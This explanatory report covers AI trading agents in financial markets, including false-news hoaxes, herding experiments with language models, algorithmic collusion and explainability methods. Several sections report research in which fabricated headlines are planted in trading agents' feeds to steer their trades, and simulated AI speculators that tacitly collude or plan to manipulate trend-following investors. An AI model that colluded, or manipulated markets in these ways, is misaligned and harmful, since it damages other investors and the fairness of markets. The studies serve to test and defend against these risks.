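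The shortage of waiting orders also mattered. In the two weeks to 11 April, the volume of waiting orders in S&P 500 futures fell by about 90%, according to Global Trading's *S&P500 futures liquidity declined 90% at height of tariff turmoil*. When so few orders are waiting, a purchase of a given size moves the price much further, whoever makes it. CME Group, which runs the futures exchange and has an interest in showing that its market works well, notes that trading volume on 7 April was about double the first-quarter average.

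Two days later, Trump did announce a 90-day pause on some tariffs for every country except China, and the S&P 500 rose 9.5% that day. The false headline was close to the real announcement, so a model that screened headlines for plausibility would probably not have rejected it.

### Planting false news in an agent's feed

Hoaxes on this scale are too rare to show how trading agents built on language models would handle them, so researchers plant false stories in simulations. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) did this over 10,000 decisions on 15 stocks, using historical prices and no real money. The invented events included the overnight arrest of a chief executive. The fabricated news succeeded 62% of the time on average, compared with 14% for attacks aimed at the agent's controls. It worked because it shared the features that make real news credible, and the paper concludes that no filter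 that examines only the text can tell fake news from real.

*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, collects similar results. In one experiment, researchers altered a single day's headlines in ways a person would hardly notice. The trading agents' annual returns fell by 3.67 percentage points on average and by 17.7 points in the worst case. The altered headlines also fooled FinBERT 67% or 99% of the time, depending on the kind of change. *AutoRedTrader* (2026) generated false financial news and refined it based on the agent's reactions. The survey reports that 69% of these items reached the agent's decision and 26.7% changed the trade. In a third experiment, a competitor changed how market data was presented but left every number correct, and the agent's prices still shifted.

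These results can be consistent with Wang's benchmark, where removing the headlines hardly changed agents' returns. Wang's headlines were mostly routine, while an attacker writes a story to change a decision. An attack can also succeed without losing the agent much money, since the 62% measures how often the agent did what the attacker wanted. A simulation on old prices cannot show whether enough money would follow for the attacker to profit.

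### What would have stopped the false headlines?

A trading program that waits for several sources to confirm a report should also trace each one to its origin. In 2013 waiting would have been enough, because the story came from one account and AP denied it five minutes later. In 2025 a program that waited for three outlets would have had its confirmation by about 10:20 and bought near the top of the rally. But CNBC was repeating social media posts, and Reuters was repeating CNBC. The story originated in a television interview that anyone could have checked since 8:30.

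Waiting also costs money when the news is true. Let q be the probability that a headline is false, L the loss from trading on a false one, and d the extra gain from trading at once on a true one. Waiting pays if:

q × L > (1 − q) × d

If d is 0.4%, the first hour's move in Wang's sample of large companies, and L is 1%, as in 2013, waiting an hour pays only when more than 29% of such headlines are false. The threshold falls to about 6% if L is 6%, which is what someone who bought at the top in 2025 lost. An established news agency is wrong far less often than either threshold, so a fund that always waits will probably earn less than one that never does, even though the market would be calmer if everybody waited. It makes more sense to wait only when an extraordinary claim comes from a single account.

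Checking the time and place of publication catches recirculated old stories and claims about filings that don't exist. It would not have caught the 2013 tweet, which appeared on AP's real account at the stated time. Official channels can carry false documents too. In May 2015, someone filed a fake takeover bid for the cosmetics company Avon on EDGAR, the SEC's public database of company filings, and Avon's shares briefly jumped by about 20%. These checks also require a record of what the agent received and where it came from. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found that only one of the systems it reviewed logs the path from evidence to trade.

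Exchanges can also pause trading. After the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow fell about 9% within minutes, American regulators expanded the use of circuit breakers, as Currency News' *The fake tariff rally* recounts. The whole stock market pauses if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close. The 2013 drop was much too small to trigger this rule, which doesn't apply to rises and so could not have interrupted the 2025 rally. Single stocks have price bands, and trading in a stock pauses for five minutes if its price gets stuck at the edge of its band. Five minutes would have been just long enough for AP's correction in 2013, but in 2025 the denial came 24 minutes after prices began to rise.

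*Fake News, Real Crashes* recommends limiting position size because the limit works even when every check fails. Suppose the fund with 20,000 shares in the pump maker, worth €1 million, sells them all on a false report and buys them back 4% higher. It loses €40,000. If its rules let a single headline trigger the sale of at most a quarter of the holding, it loses €10,000. But when the report is true, the fund also avoids only a quarter of the loss.

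### Who downloads the annual report

A company can influence a model without saying anything false, by choosing words that the model scores favorably. *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) examined whether companies do this. The study first had to identify which companies' filings computers were reading.

Until June 2017, the SEC published logs of every request to EDGAR, with the time, the document and the IP address. Cao and colleagues counted an address as a machine on any day when it downloaded filings from more than 50 companies, and added the requests that the logs attributed to web crawlers. By this measure, machine downloads of annual and quarterly reports grew from about 361,000 in 2003 to 165 million in 2016, and from 39% to 78% of all downloads. For each new filing, they averaged the machine downloads of the company's filings over the previous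 four quarters, which is roughly what the company could have known when it wrote the new one.

A download doesn't prove that a program analysed the text, and the researchers treat the number as an upper bound. But half of the ten largest downloaders were well-known quantitative hedge funds, including Renaissance Technologies and Citadel. When a filing's expected machine downloads were one standard deviation higher, the first trade in the profitable direction came 13 to 22 seconds sooner after its release. The gap between buying and selling prices, which other investors pay for, also widened more after such filings, presumably because dealers feared trading with someone who had already processed the document.

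Companies with more machine readers also produced filings that were easier for software to process, for example with tables that a program can separate from the text. The number of downloads by people was not related to how easily software could process the filings. This adaptation is harmless and probably useful to everyone.

### Words that companies avoid

Cao and colleagues used the 2011 publication of the Loughran-McDonald word list as a natural experiment. If companies write for machines, those with many machine readers should have started avoiding the words on the new list, but they would have had no new reason to avoid words that only the older Harvard dictionary counts as negative.

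The data fit this prediction. Until 2010, the use of listed negative words followed parallel trends at companies with many and few machine downloads. From 2012, a one-standard-deviation increase in machine downloads was associated with a further drop of about 0.1 listed negative words per 100. The average filing has 1.63 per 100, so a 40,000-word report would have about 610 instead of 650. The use of Harvard's negative words did not fall, and it rose slightly in one version of the test, which suggests that companies replaced listed words with synonyms. "Restatement", "declined", "misstatement" and "closure" were among the words whose use fell most.

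The pump maker could do the same with its gloomy announcement, which scored −0.5 on a word count. It could write instead that demand "has softened" and that "bringing production together at fewer sites will lead to one-off charges". The plant would still close, but if none of the new words is on the list, only "strong" would count and the score would rise to +1.

Companies about to raise money avoided the listed words more, and those in industries with a high risk of lawsuits avoided them less. This pattern makes sense if managers weigh the benefit of a better score against the danger of misleading investors. Luke Ellis, then chief executive of the investment firm Man Group, told the *Financial Times* that he had been coached to avoid certain words and phrases that algorithms might pick up.

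The evidence is strong but not conclusive. The companies that machines download most are large and heavily traded, and after 2011 many companies had less bad news as they recovered from the financial crisis. Cao and colleagues controlled for restructurings, restatements and forced changes of chief executive, and the result held. The word list had also been online since 2009, so 2011 is not a precise starting point, although few researchers cited the list before then. The list predicted returns less well after 2011, perhaps because companies learned to avoid its words, but published patterns often weaken anyway.

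Replacing words is less effective against a model that processes whole sentences, so Cao and colleagues repeated the test around the release of BERT in 2018. Companies with more shareholders that had AI staff, or headquarters in states with more IT graduates, reduced the share of negative sentences in management's discussion of the year more than other companies did. The data leave out 2018 and end in 2019, so this result rests on a single year after BERT's release.

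### Voices and scripts

Investors also run software on recordings of earnings calls. Cao and colleagues analysed 43,462 recordings from 2010 to 2016 with a program that scores how positive and how excited a voice sounds. When machine downloads were one standard deviation higher, voices scored 0.28 standard deviations more positive. The link with excitement was much weaker. Controlling for how far earnings had beaten analysts' forecasts barely changed the results. But there was no event like the 2011 word list to allow a before-and-after comparison, and companies that attract quantitative funds may also be the ones that pay for voice coaching. A separate study of nearly 29,000 calls, described by Chicago Booth, looked at mumbling and mispronunciation. Its researchers argue that managers may vary how clearly they speak according to their own financial interests.

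Since 2023, executives have been able to use language models to write their earnings-call scripts. *The Influence of AI-Like Text on Responses To Disclosure* found that text resembling AI output became significantly more common in prepared remarks after the release of GPT-4, but not in managers' answers to questions. On average, this text was more positive and less uncertain than other text. *More Than Human*, which covers calls from 2015 to 2024, also found that AI-generated language was more positive. But managers with stronger reasons to mislead the market used it less, and it did not appear to help them mislead. CommPRO's *How Disclosure Language Influences Retail Investor Attention* estimates that AI generated up to 4.5% of new disclosure text in 2024, although nearly 60% of investor-relations staff in a 2025 survey used AI in their work.

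These studies measure who writes with AI, so they don't show whether companies are writing for AI readers. An optimistic script may just reflect the default style of the language model used to write it. Either way, a model fitted to older calls will treat the extra optimism as good news unless someone refits it. Answers to analysts' questions are harder to prepare in advance, so a signal that gives them more weight should be harder to influence, as long as executives answer without a language model's help.

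## Simulated markets of AI traders and the warnings of central banks

A false headline moves prices further when many programs react to it in the same way. Regulators worry more broadly that if many firms rely on the same few language models and the same data, they may all sell at once and turn an ordinary fall into a crash. This would be a form of herding, in which investors trade in the same direction because they copy one another or rely on the same inputs or models. Some economists expect instead that programs that interpret news well will keep prices steadier than people do. Nearly all the experiments on the question use simulated markets, and a small change in the rules or the prompt can reverse the result.

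### How trading alike could deepen a crash

Suppose 100 funds each trade €1 million of shares on the same morning, and each is as likely to buy as to sell. If their decisions are unrelated, most of the orders cancel out. The typical gap between total buying and total selling is:

typical gap = €1 million × √(N × (1 + (N − 1) × r))

Here N is the number of funds and r is the correlation between any two funds' decisions. The gap is €10 million when r is 0, €33 million when r is 0.1, and €100 million when r is 1. Even a correlation of 0.1 more than triples the amount that others have to buy or sell.

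Borrowing makes this worse. A fund with €1 million of its own money and €4 million of loans holds €5 million of shares. If prices drop 4%, the shares are worth €4.8 million and the fund's own money shrinks to €0.8 million. To return to its original ratio of shares to own money, it must sell €0.8 million of shares, which pushes prices down for every other fund in the same position.

Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in February 2025 that generative AI could "lead to herding behavior and the concentration of risk", as Treasury & Risk (2025) reported. The economists Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann had argued in 2024 that AI would probably make crises more intense because it responds quickly to shocks. Also in 2024, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators from the G20 and other economies, warned that widespread use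 of AI could make firms' modelling more alike and their trades more correlated.

According to PYMNTS's *Bank of England Warns of Higher Market Volatility From AI-Driven Trading*, a Bank of England policy paper warned that firms with similar models and data could take similar positions and amplify shocks, but added that better risk management and more personalised strategies could reduce herding. Lopez-Lira and Tang's theory also describes a benefit, with prices absorbing news faster as more investors use a good language model.

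Agreement among models does no harm by itself. If bad news cuts the value of the pump maker's shares from €50 to €47, and every fund's model values them at €47, the price drops to €47 and stops, because any of the funds would buy below that. The price can fall too far if all the models make the same mistake and value the shares at €44, or if funds have to sell regardless of their models' output. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how often models share errors, and who would be left to trade against them.

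### A herding game for professionals and language models

The experiment that optimists cite most is in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, by the Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2025). They had language models play a game that Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals in London and published in 2009. Eight traders deal in one asset, which is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100. Each trader gets a private hint, either white or blue. The hint is white with 70% probability if the asset is worth 100, and blue with 70% probability if it is worth 0. A computer picks the traders one at a time. Before each pick, every trader states what they would do for each colour of hint. The chosen trader buys one unit, sells one unit or does nothing, and the others see the trade but not the hint.

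A computerised market maker sets the price at the asset's expected value, given the trades so far. The price starts at 50. Suppose the first trader gets a white hint. The asset is now worth 70 to her on average, so she buys, and the market maker raises the price to 70. If the next trader also gets white, his estimate is:

100 × (0.7 × 0.7) / (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 84.5

The second trader also buys, and the price rises to 84.5. The third trader gets a blue hint, which cancels one of the white hints and returns her estimate to 70, below the price, so she should sell. The price already reflects everything earlier trades revealed, so a trader's own hint is the only new information, and following it always pays.

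Another version makes copying profitable. The market maker believes there is only a 15% chance of any news about the asset and that most orders are random, so two purchases raise the price only to 57.9. A trader who receives a hint knows that there was news and that 95% of the other traders probably had hints too. After two purchases, she values the asset at 83.6 before looking at her own hint. Even with a blue hint, she values it at 68.6, well above the price, so she should ignore the hint and buy with the crowd.

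Hansen and Lee used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Amazon's Nova Pro, and averaged the results. All eight traders in a session ran on the same model.

| Decision | Professionals, news certain | Models, news certain | Professionals, news in doubt | Models, news in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the hint, whichever colour | 45.7% | 61.0% | 50.9% | 97.4% |
| Follow one colour, do nothing on the other | 19.6% | 29.5% | 20.1% | 2.6% |
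| Same trade whatever the colour | 19.0% | 9.4% | 12.0% | 0% |
| No trade whatever the colour | 12.3% | 0.1% | 16.5% | 0% |

The models never followed the crowd in either version. They ignored their hints in 9.4% of decisions, and in those cases they always traded against the crowd. When the professionals ignored their hints, they sometimes followed the crowd and sometimes traded against it. The published data do not show how often they did each, although trading against the crowd was more common when news was certain. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) repeats the usual summary of this result, that the models ignored their hints in 0–9% of decisions and people in roughly 20%. Those figures count every trade made regardless of the hint, including trades against the crowd, so they overstate how much the professionals herded.

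Hansen and Lee call it rational to follow the hint. But when news was in doubt, copying would have earned more in 37% of the models' decisions, and the models never copied in those cases. The models' written reasons show that in nearly two thirds of cases they valued the asset at 70 or 30 from the hint alone and ignored what the earlier trades implied. One agent was willing to buy at 15.52 on a blue hint because it valued the asset at 30. The earlier sales had lowered the price for good reason, and the right estimate was about 7. So the models avoided herding largely because of this error.

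When Hansen and Lee added a line to the prompt in cases where copying was the better choice, the models herded in 47% of decisions in the version with doubtful news, and their average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15.0 units of the game's currency. A trading firm would presumably tune its models for profit, so this variant may better reflect practice. Nova Pro still did not herd, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 herded in 75% of decisions. Liu notes in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a discussion of the paper, that theory does not settle the direction of the effect, since programs might show less human bias or reproduce it.

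Changing the colours produced the result closest to what regulators fear. With green for good news and red for bad, the average results hardly changed. With red for good and green for bad, Claude 3.5 Sonnet traded against its hint in every decision, although the instructions explained the colours. Every trader in those sessions ran on that model, so they all made the same mistake. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most advanced of the four, was unaffected. Telling a model that greed and fear partly drove its decisions made little difference, as did making the prize worthless or worth a million pounds per unit.

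The game also deliberately leaves out the danger of shared models. Each trader draws a separate hint, so the hints differ even when the models are identical. But two funds that give the same announcement to the same model get nearly the same hint. Hansen and Lee say they tested only whether traders copy one another, and that shared models are a separate concern.

### Six forecasters and one price

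*Machine Spirits* (2026) recreates a different laboratory market, in which beliefs set the price directly. Cars Hommes and colleagues first ran such markets with people in the 2000s. Six participants forecast the price of an asset over 50 periods, and the computer sets each price from their average forecast:

price = (average forecast of the next price + dividend) / (1 + interest rate)

Hommes and colleagues used a dividend of 3 and an interest rate of 5%, so the asset is worth 3 / 0.05 = 60. But if the six forecasters predict 70 on average, the price is (70 + 3) / 1.05, or about 69.5, and their forecast looks almost correct. A shared error can therefore last for many periods, and the human groups often produced long swings or bubbles.

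The researchers replaced the people with six language-model agents and found that different models behave very differently. They call these differences "machine spirits", after "animal spirits", John Maynard Keynes's phrase for the optimism that drives human investors. Earlier researchers had found that newer reasoning models tend to price assets near their fundamental value. If every firm used a model of that kind, the market might become calmer, whereas a single popular model that tended to follow trends would make it more volatile. Regulators would need to know which models firms use as well as how many.

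### Learning traders that stop competing

A market of AI traders can also work badly because the traders limit how much they trade. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated speculators who know what an asset is worth and learn by trial and error how much to trade. Each uses Q-learning, in which a program estimates what every possible action earns and updates the estimate after each attempt. Yang (2025), in a discussion of the paper, describes the setting as an endlessly repeated version of Albert Kyle's 1985 market model, in which the price responds to the total of informed traders' orders and random ones.

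As a simplified example of what the speculators stand to gain, suppose two funds know that the pump maker's shares, priced at €50, are worth €53, and that every 1,000 shares bought raise the price by 10 cents.

| Shares bought by each fund | Price | Profit of each fund |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (competition) | €52.00 | €10,000 |
| 7,500 (both hold back) | €51.50 | €11,250 |
| 11,250 against 7,500 (one breaks ranks) | €51.88 | €12,656 and €8,438 |

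Both funds earn more if both hold back, but each is tempted to buy more. Dou and colleagues found two ways that learning programs settle on holding back without communicating.

With a price-trigger strategy, the programs use the price to detect and punish excessive trading. A fund cannot see its rival's orders, but if the price ends at €51.88 instead of €51.50, it can infer that the rival bought too much and then trade competitively for a while. Buying too much gains the rival €1,406 once, but each day of competition afterwards costs it €1,250, so two days of punishment are enough to deter it. This works only if random orders move the price little, since otherwise a fund could not tell a rival's extra purchase from noise. It also requires many investors who do not respond to information, because they keep prices from adjusting fully and leave a profit worth protecting.

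Elsewhere the cause is a flaw in learning that Dou and colleagues call over-pruning bias. Suppose a bold order earns €10,000 on average, but either gains €40,000 or loses €20,000, depending on random trades by others. A cautious order earns €8,000 on average, with much smaller swings. Leaving out the part of the formula that counts future profits, the program updates its estimates like this:

new estimate = 0.8 × old estimate + 0.2 × latest profit

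If the bold order loses €20,000 once, its estimate falls from €10,000 to 0.8 × 10,000 − 0.2 × 20,000 = €4,000. The program switches to the cautious order and seldom tries the bold one again, so it never corrects the estimate. A lucky result would have raised the estimate to €16,000, but the program would then have kept placing bold orders and corrected the estimate as it learned their true value. Programs built in the same way all abandon bold orders, and each then profits from its rivals' caution.

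In an earlier version of the paper, Dou and colleagues attributed the combined effect to "artificial intelligence and stupidity". Prices reveal less of what informed traders know, and other investors may find it harder to trade without moving the price. These harms differ from a crash caused by herding, although a random price jump could set off a period of punishment in which the programs suddenly trade much more.

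In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the financial writer Aaron Brown (2025) objects to the word collusion, asking, "How can you have secret agreements without agreements?" He has a point about the law, since competition law generally looks for an agreement or some communication. But ordinary caution about moving the market does not explain the simulated profits, which exceed what the same speculators would earn in competition, even when each allows for its own effect on the price.

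The bigger reason for doubt is that Q-learning programs start with no knowledge and must repeat the same game a very large number of times before their behaviour settles. Real markets change too fast for this, and LLM trading agents don't learn this way. Still, programs that firms train in simulators could carry the same behaviour into a real market.

### Drawing in the trend-followers

Two of the same researchers, Itay Goldstein and Winston Dou, have since studied AI that plans. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes their new work, which shows how informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate positive-feedback investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall.

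The idea goes back to another 1990 paper by De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann, the economists behind the standard theory of investor mood. Suppose the pump maker's shares are worth €50. Speculators buy, pushing the price to €51. The next day, trend-followers see the rise and buy, pushing it to €53. The speculators sell to them, and the price returns to €50. If the speculators bought at €50.50 on average and sold at €52, they made €1.50 a share at the trend-followers' expense. An agent would have to plan at least two steps ahead to make the first purchase, because the shares are worth no more than they cost. A small speculator can't move the price enough alone, so the scheme is most profitable when several act together, and it fails if one of them sells early.

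LLM agents could also be the victims. Barton and colleagues found that their agents favoured the three biggest gainers listed in the prompt, so anyone who could push a coin onto that list would have had ready buyers.

### From simulations to real markets

Simulations let researchers see information that is missing from real trading data. Hansen and Lee knew the hint each trader received, so they could tell a copied trade from an independent one. In a real market, many funds may sell on the same day because they copied one another, because they use the same model, or because they each read the same bad news correctly. The trades look identical in all three cases. Economists call the last one spurious herding.

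But a simulated crowd reacts only to what its designers included. The games above have one asset, and none of the traders can run out of borrowed money. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026), which studies coordination failures among simulated agents, describes its results as behaviour under controlled conditions, not as a forecast of real crises. The mathematical argument in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* assumes that AI agents herd more when markets are under stress, but the paper reports that no experiment has tested this. Its measure of worst-case losses also does not distinguish sensible copying from foolish copying, because both add to the losses.

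Wang's replay of 2020 hints at how AI traders might behave under stress. As a group, the six models sold most of their shares between the February peak and the March low. Their orders didn't affect the historical prices, and many people sold that month too. Still, the selling doesn't fit well with the idea that AI traders stay calm and rely on their own information.

Real trading data show crowding, but mostly among traders not using AI. In August 2007 several quantitative hedge funds lost heavily within days, although the wider stock market was fairly calm. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo later simulated a simple strategy like those the funds used, buying recent losers and selling recent winners. It lost almost 7% over three days and regained almost 6% on the fourth. Khandani and Lo suggested that one or more funds had sold holdings in a hurry, which hurt every other fund with similar positions.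 The funds had arrived at similar trades by applying ordinary statistics to similar data.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, describes how hedge funds are trading government bonds in several countries with similar strategies and a lot of borrowed money, and how their selling contributed to a recent rise in French yields. The Bank does not attribute this to AI. The effects on other bond markets, including Britain's, were limited.

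The clearest case with language models is Barton and colleagues' system for trading joke cryptocurrencies, in which 1,544 accounts, 44% of those that users had funded, bought the same coin within an hour. All the accounts ran on one model with a common design. This shows that a shared model can synchronise more than a thousand real accounts, though in a market far smaller and odder than the stock market. The best available evidence for shares is indirect, such as how rarely GPT-4 and Gemini disagreed in Kim and colleagues' test.

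### What central banks have said

In *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024), Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, described "deep trading agents" that operate partly on their own and that their owners only partly understand. They might collude in ways that people would struggle to detect, or fail in turmoil that they weren't prepared for, Kitco (2024) reported. In October 2025 he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that point (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026 he was warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of buy and sell orders that markets depend on (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

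A committee of MPs accused the Bank of England of waiting to see what would happen with AI. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the charge in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026). The Bank is running scenario analyses and simulations that focus on herding, and is working with other countries on how AI agents might affect trading, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

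Breeden went further on 30 June in *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), a speech on cyber risk, markets and payments at the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra, Portugal. According to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*, she said that the rules were not written with autonomous agents in mind, and that firms could not realistically have a person approve everything an agent does. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading 'kill switches' to contain AI meltdowns* (2026) noted that firms so far use autonomous AI mainly for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. Her most immediate concern was cyberattacks, according to Central Banking's *Agentic AI's 'step change' poses systemic cyber risks*.

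Andrew Bailey, chair of the FSB and governor of the Bank of England, also emphasised other risks in a letter to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors on 28 August: the high valuations of AI companies, the rise in borrowing by investors, and advanced AI's effect on cyber risk. Randall's (2026) account of the letter, in *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets*, mentions no warning about models that trade alike. A fall in the price of AI companies could do more damage in the near term than AI traders could.

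In the November *Financial Stability Report*, the Bank's committee writes that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control both individual agents and groups of interacting agents, and that shared technologies and providers are tying financial firms more closely together. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the committee also looked at what happens when many agents at different institutions respond to similar information.

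### Halts, tests and lists of providers

Breeden has proposed "circuit breakers or kill switches" that could limit or stop trading across the whole market, according to *The Times*, as quoted by AGCC. American exchanges already have a market-wide halt, while European ones mostly pause trading in single shares. A halt gives people time to check a false report and lets funds find money to meet their lenders' demands. But the prospect of a halt can frighten investors into selling early. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after 7%. The rule closed the market twice in the first four trading days, the second time within half an hour of opening, and the regulator suspended it that evening.

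A switch that stopped only the AI agents could also remove buyers along with sellers when prices are falling. Some of those agents may be supplying the orders that others trade against, as market-making programs did in Scharnowski's study of President Trump's tweets.

Breeden also wants supervisors to run stress tests of disruptions that hit several firms at once. Ordinary stress tests check whether one firm could survive a given fall in prices. When firms herd, their sales cause further falls, so a useful test would have to feed each firm's sales back into the prices that the others face. Hall proposed in 2024 that trading firms should test their models extensively against one another before using them, and hold managers responsible for what the models do. Dou and colleagues' results suggest that an examiner in such tests could nudge the price and see whether an agent suddenly trades more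 aggressively, as a price-trigger strategy would. This check would miss over-pruning, which involves no punishment, so an examiner would also have to compare the agents' orders with the competitive level.

In October 2025 the FSB published a report on how authorities can track firms' adoption of AI and their dependence on a few providers. A list of providers is a useful start, but it is only a rough measure of how similarly firms will trade. In Wang's benchmark, two runs of the same model ended about five percentage points apart, so two funds with the same provider can behave quite differently. GPT-4 and Gemini, which come from different providers, mostly agreed. To find out how closely firms' decisions match, supervisors would have to give the same news to the firms' own systems, with their own prompts and limits, and compare the resulting orders.

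## Looking inside a model that reads financial text

Supervisors might look for herding by comparing the orders that different firms' models produce, which they can do without knowing how the models work. Finding out why a model produced a sell signal is harder. Software can estimate how much each input contributed to the output, researchers can search a network's internal activity for recognisable concepts, and anyone can ask a language model to explain its output. The model's explanations are the easiest to read, but in tests they sometimes left out information that had changed the forecast. People also disagree about whether a firm needs explanations if it can test and limit a model instead.

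### Four people, four explanations

Suppose a model processes the pump maker's profit warning and forecasts a return of minus 2%, and the fund sells its shares. The portfolio manager, who must decide whether to trust the forecast, wants to know whether it came from the lowered profit forecast, the plant closure or just the company's name. The risk officer cares more about whether the same concept drives the forecasts for forty other shares, and when they would all be wrong together. A client who lost money on the sale wants a plain explanation. A supervisor wants evidence that the firm could have noticed a fault, and the name of the person responsible for noticing it.

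In *Managing explanations*, a paper for the Bank for International Settlements, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) call an explanation local if it covers a single output and global if it covers the model's general behaviour. They note that most existing rules on models don't distinguish between audiences. For a layperson they favour the counterfactual, a statement of what would have changed the result. For example, a fund might tell a client that it would have kept a company's shares if the company had closed a plant without lowering its forecast. The paper also cites the view that people can follow only about seven rules at a time, so even an accurate, complete account of a network with billions of weights would be too complex for anyone to understand.

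### Sharing out a score

Kraus and Feuerriegel's single-word test could not explain individual forecasts made by their network. The most popular method that can is SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. It adapts to machine learning a method that the economist Lloyd Shapley developed in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its members.

Suppose a model scores a company 0 when there is no news. It gives a score of 4 if the only headline is "guidance raised" (the company expects higher profits than before), −2 if the only headline is "lawsuit", and 0 if both appear. The method adds the headlines one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each one contributes:

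| Order | "Guidance raised" contributes | "Lawsuit" contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance first | 4 − 0 = +4 | 0 − 4 = −4 |
| Lawsuit first | 0 − (−2) = +2 | −2 − 0 = −2 |
| Average | +3 | −3 |

The averages always add up to the difference between the score with all the inputs and the score with none, which is 0 here. They show that the model found two strong pieces of news that cancel out, which the manager couldn't see from the score.

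These attributions don't show how the score would change if the lawsuit report turned out to be false. It would rise from 0 to 4, not to 3 as the attributions might suggest. The two headlines together score 2 points less than the sum of their separate scores, and the method splits this shortfall equally between them, even though the lawsuit may be the only reason for it.

With 20 headlines there are more than a million combinations to score, so the software usually samples some of them. It also replaces each missing headline with a stand-in, such as an empty line or a typical headline, and the choice of stand-in can change the attributions.

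Correlated inputs cause worse problems. Suppose four news agencies report the raised guidance, and the model adds 4 points if it finds at least one such headline and subtracts 2 for the lawsuit. Each of the four headlines then gets +1 and the lawsuit gets −2, so a chart of the attributions ranks the lawsuit first, though the guidance has twice the effect. When inputs are correlated, the software may also run the model on impossible cases. To find how much the profit margin in the pump maker's accounts contributed, it might combine this year's sales of €960 million and operating profit of €67 million with last year's margin of 9%. No company can report those three figures together, because the sales and profit imply a margin of 7%. The model has never trained on anything like them, so its output is arbitrary, but the software still includes it in the average.

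Attributions can be unstable too. Two networks that differ only in their random starting weights may make nearly the same forecasts even though one relies on operating profit and the other on the margin. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list instability among the main limits of such methods, along with the lack of an accepted way to check whether an explanation is correct. They also cite research showing that someone can manipulate an opaque model so that its explanations look harmless. Even so, a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found that SHAP was one of the two methods British financial firms used most.

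Attributions like these mean little to most people, so Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Externalization for Faithful Large Language Model Narratives of Stock Return Predictions*, had a language model turn them into prose. The attributions covered changes over six months and came from a separate model that ranks stocks. When the language model had to work out the changes and relationships itself, its text agreed with the evidence 69.6% of the time on their measure. When it received them ready-made and software checked each claim, the figure was 99.6% for the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. These figures measure agreement with the attributions, so if the attributions are misleading, the prose will be too.

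### Splitting a model's activity into concepts

Attribution changes only the model's input and does not examine its internals. *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (Chen, Didisheim and colleagues, 2025) looks inside Gemma 2, an open Google model with 9 billion weights. As text passes through the model, each layer updates a list of 3,584 numbers. No single number stands for "debt" or "inflation", because the model has to represent far more concepts than it has numbers. Each concept is spread over many numbers, and each number helps represent many concepts.

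A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to undo this compression. Its encoder turns the 3,584 numbers into a list of 131,072, called features, and its decoder tries to rebuild the original list from them. Training minimises

rebuilding error + λ × number of active features

where λ sets how heavily training penalises each feature that isn't zero. Suppose the internal state had only two numbers, and training had found three concepts. Each unit of "falling profit" adds (1, 0), each unit of "legal trouble" adds (0, 1), and each unit of "recession" adds (0.7, 0.7). The state (2.1, 2.1) could then be 2.1 units each of falling profit and legal trouble, or 3 units of recession. The autoencoder will choose recession, because it needs one concept instead of two. This is usually sensible, but it's a preference for short descriptions and not proof that the model "thinks" in those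 terms.

Google had already trained the autoencoder, but its features had no reliable financial labels, and many relate to subjects like cooking or sport. Chen, Didisheim and colleagues chose 46 economic topics, from dividend policy to tariffs, and used a GPT model to write phrases that a financial journalist might use about each. They assigned each feature to the topic whose phrases activated it most strongly and selectively, and kept the 7,278 clearest features. To check the labels, they prompted Gemma for three concepts from finance or economics while increasing the activation of one topic's features. When they did this for "Derivatives", the output included words like "option" and "straddle".

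### Which concepts drive the forecasts

A concept can be active without affecting the answer. For each *Wall Street Journal* article, the researchers asked Gemma whether the news would raise or lower one of 14 economic variables, and calculated each feature's influence:

contribution = activation × sensitivity of the answer to that activation

The answer is measured here as the natural logarithm of the odds of "increase" against "decrease". If a feature for job cuts has an activation of 3 and each unit of activation lowers the logarithm by 0.2, the feature contributes −0.6, which cuts the odds of "increase" by about 45%.

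The results are mostly what an economist would hope for. When Gemma forecast business investment, corporate finance concepts made up 61% of the total influence. For the yield on top-rated company bonds, financial market concepts had the largest share at 31%, most of it from concepts about bonds.

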